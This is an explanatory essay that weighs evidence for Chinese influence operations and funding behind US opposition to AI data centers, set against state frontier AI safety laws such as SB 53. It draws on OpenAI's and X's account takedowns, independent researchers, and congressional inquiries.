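In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls their work the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. OpenAI doesn't explain what first made it suspicious, but it could see what the users typed. They wrote in Simplified Chinese, used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on China, and posed as Americans in their online comments. They also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which described how to build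 believable accounts and avoid detection on Facebook. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. This connects them to the Chinese state but is far from showing that Beijing ordered the campaign.

The comments were about electricity bills. In one case, the users asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, which sets what power plants earn for being available when demand peaks. They took the story from a regional newspaper, blamed data centers for the rising prices, and posted the strips on X beside links to genuine news. The same accounts also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad.

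OpenAI's report doesn't mention any state bill on frontier AI or any sponsor of one. It describes a second group of accounts that attacked American tariffs and technological dominance, but those posts weren't about safety laws either.

OpenAI does not say how many people saw the data center posts, but it found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he had seen no sign the operation had succeeded in interfering with it, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

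OpenAI might be tempted to exaggerate a Chinese campaign against its industry, because it needs many new data centers and its president, Greg Brockman, has helped to fund Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposes state bills on frontier AI. That makes its finding that the campaign failed more believable than a claim of great influence would have been. Someone outside OpenAI still needs to confirm that the accounts existed and who ran them.

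### The bot farm on X

Partial confirmation came at the end of August, when X said it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). The posts were very similar to those OpenAI had described. Tom's Hardware's *X busts 200,000-strong Chinese bot farm* lists accounts with names such as Thomas Jackson and Patricia Robinson, which shared stories about a 76 percent price rise at the grid operator PJM and added cartoons and angry commentary.

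Renée DiResta, who used to analyse influence networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, thinks OpenAI and X may have found parts of the same operation. X isn't neutral either, since its owner, Elon Musk, also has an AI company that needs data centers. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China or their reach. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls that platforms used to share this kind of data with outside researchers, who could check it.

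Darren Linvill, who co-leads a centre at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns, came closest to checking OpenAI's claims independently. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he reconstructed some of the activity and found that most of the accounts had no engagement. His work supports what OpenAI said about the campaign's reach, but it doesn't establish who ordered the posts.

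Influence campaigns often fail this badly. DiResta describes six networks linked to China and Iran that posted 705,864 tweets aimed at the 2022 midterms, about 84 percent of which didn't get a single like. She warns that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and that politicians were already claiming that 200,000 accounts were posting about AI data centers, when only 200 were. The headline of The Western Journal's *X Caught a 200K-Account Chinese Bot Farm* (2026) exaggerated in much the same way, describing the whole farm as "Pushing Panic Over AI Data Centers", although the article gave the correct number.

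Chinese state media has made the opposite mistake of understating the evidence. Science and Technology Daily's *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China* (2026) claimed that none of the accusations, including OpenAI's, came with evidence. But OpenAI had published screenshots of the posts and described the operators' own work reports.

### Neville Roy Singham

The claim about money is more serious, because an organisation with staff and a budget can do much more than a bot with no followers. In September 2026, PJ Media, a conservative website, described the fight over AI as a "full-on political information op" run by Democrats and nonprofits. It said some of them were funded by Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy American technology consultant and self-described socialist who lives in Shanghai, but gave no evidence for this. The article also quoted David Sacks, who said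 that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic, was "clearly working with these doomer groups". The "doomer" charge and the claim about Singham therefore appear in the same article, although Sacks doesn't mention Singham in the quoted remarks.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) makes a much more detailed case. The institute mainly lobbies for the cryptocurrency industry, and Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, used to work for a company that builds crypto and AI infrastructure. Still, parts of his case are well documented. In 2023, the *New York Times* used tax filings to trace Singham's funding of groups that work together and closely follow Chinese government positions. One of those groups, the People's Forum, had publicly acknowledged his support in 2021. The newspaper also found that organisations in the network had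 supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an antiwar group that his wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded. CodePink campaigns against data centers, and in January 2026 it described that campaign as part of a fight against a "new Cold War on China".

The next steps are inferences:

- **That Beijing supplies the money.** Lyman cites a charge sheet in which Delhi police called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. His conclusion says that payments in India were "judicially identified" as Chinese, but a police charge sheet is an accusation and not a court's finding.
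- **That Singham pays for the protests.** The most active group is the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small Marxist party. The Dossier's *The Shanghai Billionaire Behind America's Anti-Data Center Movement* calls him its largest documented benefactor, but also says that the party doesn't publish detailed information about its donors. Part of the argument is that PSL's leaders overlap with those of groups he funds.
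- **That the protests decided the outcome.** In *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, Lyman (2026) counts 21 PSL campaigns in 14 states that stalled about $23.6 billion of investment. The party's presence at a protest doesn't tell us whether the county would have approved the project without it.

The blogger Andy Masley reviewed the main reports in August and judged that foreign influence had a negligible effect, though he accepts that these groups, along with "lots of angry locals", helped to block projects in one or two places (Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*). He had little reason to defend the protests, since he attributes them to an opposition to building and energy use that he has come to reject.

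Much of the money in Lyman's report has no clear connection with Beijing. The largest sum, more than $2 billion, came from foreign-tied charities, including those of a Swiss and a British billionaire, and went to many kinds of American advocacy groups. This could justify requiring more disclosure of foreign donations, but a Swiss donor's gift to a climate group isn't evidence of Chinese funding.

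### Inquiries and replies

Several congressional committees are looking into Singham's network. In September 2025, Jason Smith, the Republican who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, called the People's Forum "a likely CCP-funded propaganda arm". By April 2026, he had sent formal inquiries to the People's Forum, BreakThrough News and the Tricontinental institute, and had asked the tax authorities to examine the network. The Dossier reports that his committee gave the three groups until 18 May to hand over funding records or face subpoenas. The Senate Judiciary Committee wanted the Justice Department to decide whether the groups should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which applies to people who do political work for foreign interests. As of May 2026, the government had not charged any of them under that law, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute.

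Garry's List's *The Campaign to Kill American AI Runs Through San Francisco* says that a federal grand jury is investigating nonprofits in the case for wire fraud, bank fraud and possible money laundering. An investigation doesn't establish guilt, and even proof of bank fraud wouldn't show that the nonprofits were working for China. But the grand jury can obtain bank records that journalists can't, so it could produce much better evidence than anything published so far.

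Other politicians asked about data centers directly. Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, requested a briefing on whether the government saw signs of Chinese influence. Senator Tom Cotton relied on a "recent report" about Singham's network in a letter warning the Justice Department of a campaign led by the Chinese Communist Party. He also accepted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources.

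Several groups named in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report have denied any Chinese funding or involvement, as Michigan Public notes. The investor Kevin O'Leary called two Utah organisations Chinese "cells" after they criticised his planned data center, and both have also denied any such links. One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, said O'Leary had claimed there was evidence of millions of dollars from the Communist Party. The group's tax filings showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in the previous decade. O'Leary didn't respond to questions about his evidence.

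### Data centers and frontier laws

Even if all of Lyman's inferences were correct, they would mostly concern opposition to data centers rather than calls for AI regulation. The state frontier laws don't restrict data centers, and someone who wants AI companies to publish safety plans may be happy to live near a data center. PJ Media blurs this difference by treating data centers as a symbol of a wider "war over AI".

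The politics of a data center moratorium also differ from those of SB 53. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez AI Data Center Moratorium Act would halt new data centers nationwide, which could reduce America's lead in computing power. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the bill "idiocy" for that reason, and Senator John Fetterman called it "China First" while supporting "appropriate guardrails". Someone can agree with both senators about the moratorium and still support SB 53.

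None of the investigations described here found Chinese money or fake accounts behind SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The main link they report between China and warnings about AI risk is a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol in April 2026 on "the existential threat of AI". Two of its four speakers had ties to the Chinese government. Zeng Yi heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan advises China's State Council and chairs its expert committee on AI governance. Xue called the AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and argued for cooperation on safety.

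The audience had good reason to consider whom Xue advises before accepting that claim. But Sanders invited both men openly, and governments will have to talk to people like them if they ever negotiate an agreement on AI. The Bitcoin Policy Institute itself says such talks may one day be necessary. California and New York had finished their laws before the panel took place, so it can't have influenced them.

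Other critics of the September warnings suspected an organised campaign, but not one run by China. In *What's Behind the Current Anti-AI Propaganda Campaign?*, Strom (2026) questioned how Coxon had become famous within hours. The posts he reproduced pointed to funding from effective altruism. It is fair to tell voters about such funding, but it has nothing to do with China.

### What a foreign operation can tell us

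An operation that wants to divide Americans will choose a subject they already argue about, so we would expect to find Chinese accounts in a debate whether or not they influenced it. DiResta compares the data center posts with Russian trolls who joined arguments about Black Lives Matter but didn't create America's conflict over race and policing. Samm Sacks, the China specialist at New America, also thinks Chinese state media are probably using existing narratives, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*.

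Anyone claiming that China created the opposition would have to show that there would have been much less of it otherwise. Polls by the news site Heatmap, which Masley cites, found voters evenly split in August 2025 on having a data center nearby, and 71 percent opposed by May 2026. The fake accounts were active during that period, so timing alone doesn't rule them out as a cause. But almost nobody read them, so they can't have changed the minds of a fifth of the electorate. Linvill can't exclude the possibility that China is quietly paying influencers, but he told Michigan Public that the people talking about data centers are "real people with real passions".

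Foreign support doesn't make a cause mistaken. Whether data centers raise household bills depends on the power market, not on who posts about it. A post by a contractor in China shows at most that someone there expected to gain from the argument. That deserves a little weight, but that person may simply have been trying to please a client.

Opponents of safety laws would also dislike this test if people applied it consistently. Beijing has objected to American chip controls much more openly than it has supported any safety bill, and Xue has criticised them on Chinese state television. David Sacks opposed those controls too. It would be absurd to conclude that he works for China, and his reasons for selling chips should be answered on their merits.

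### Weights, theft and chips

The frontier laws include security provisions that Beijing would probably have left out if it had designed them. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they secure model weights against transfer by "internal or external parties", which would include a spy on the company's staff as well as a hacker. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2025 that SB 53 was the strictest cybersecurity regulation for AI on the books. That may have been true at the time, but even the strictest rule in a field can require very little.

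Suppose a Chinese intelligence service copies an unreleased model from a Californian company. Weak security would not put the company in breach of that part of the law if the company had described it accurately. If the company had promised stronger security than it provided, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of training the model. The theft clause would require the company to report the theft only if it led to death or injury, so anyone worried about Chinese spies has a reason to want SB 1047's broader reporting clause back.

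The duty has some use because it forces companies to put their security practices in writing, so employees and, from 2028, Illinois auditors can check whether the companies follow them. But the companies already have a much stronger reason to guard their weights, since a thief could run the model without paying to develop it. The laws also don't stop Chinese developers from distilling American models.

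SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify their biggest customers, which might have exposed a Chinese company that was renting American chips through a front. SB 53 has no such requirement.

Many safety advocates also want the federal government to put location tags on advanced chips, which would make it harder to smuggle them to China. Alexander explains that the tags would also help officials monitor a future international pause, so the advocates have more than one motive. None of the state frontier laws requires the tags. For now, stopping the smuggling depends mostly on the Commerce Department's export office, which Alexander says had only about $50 million a year for its work on chips.
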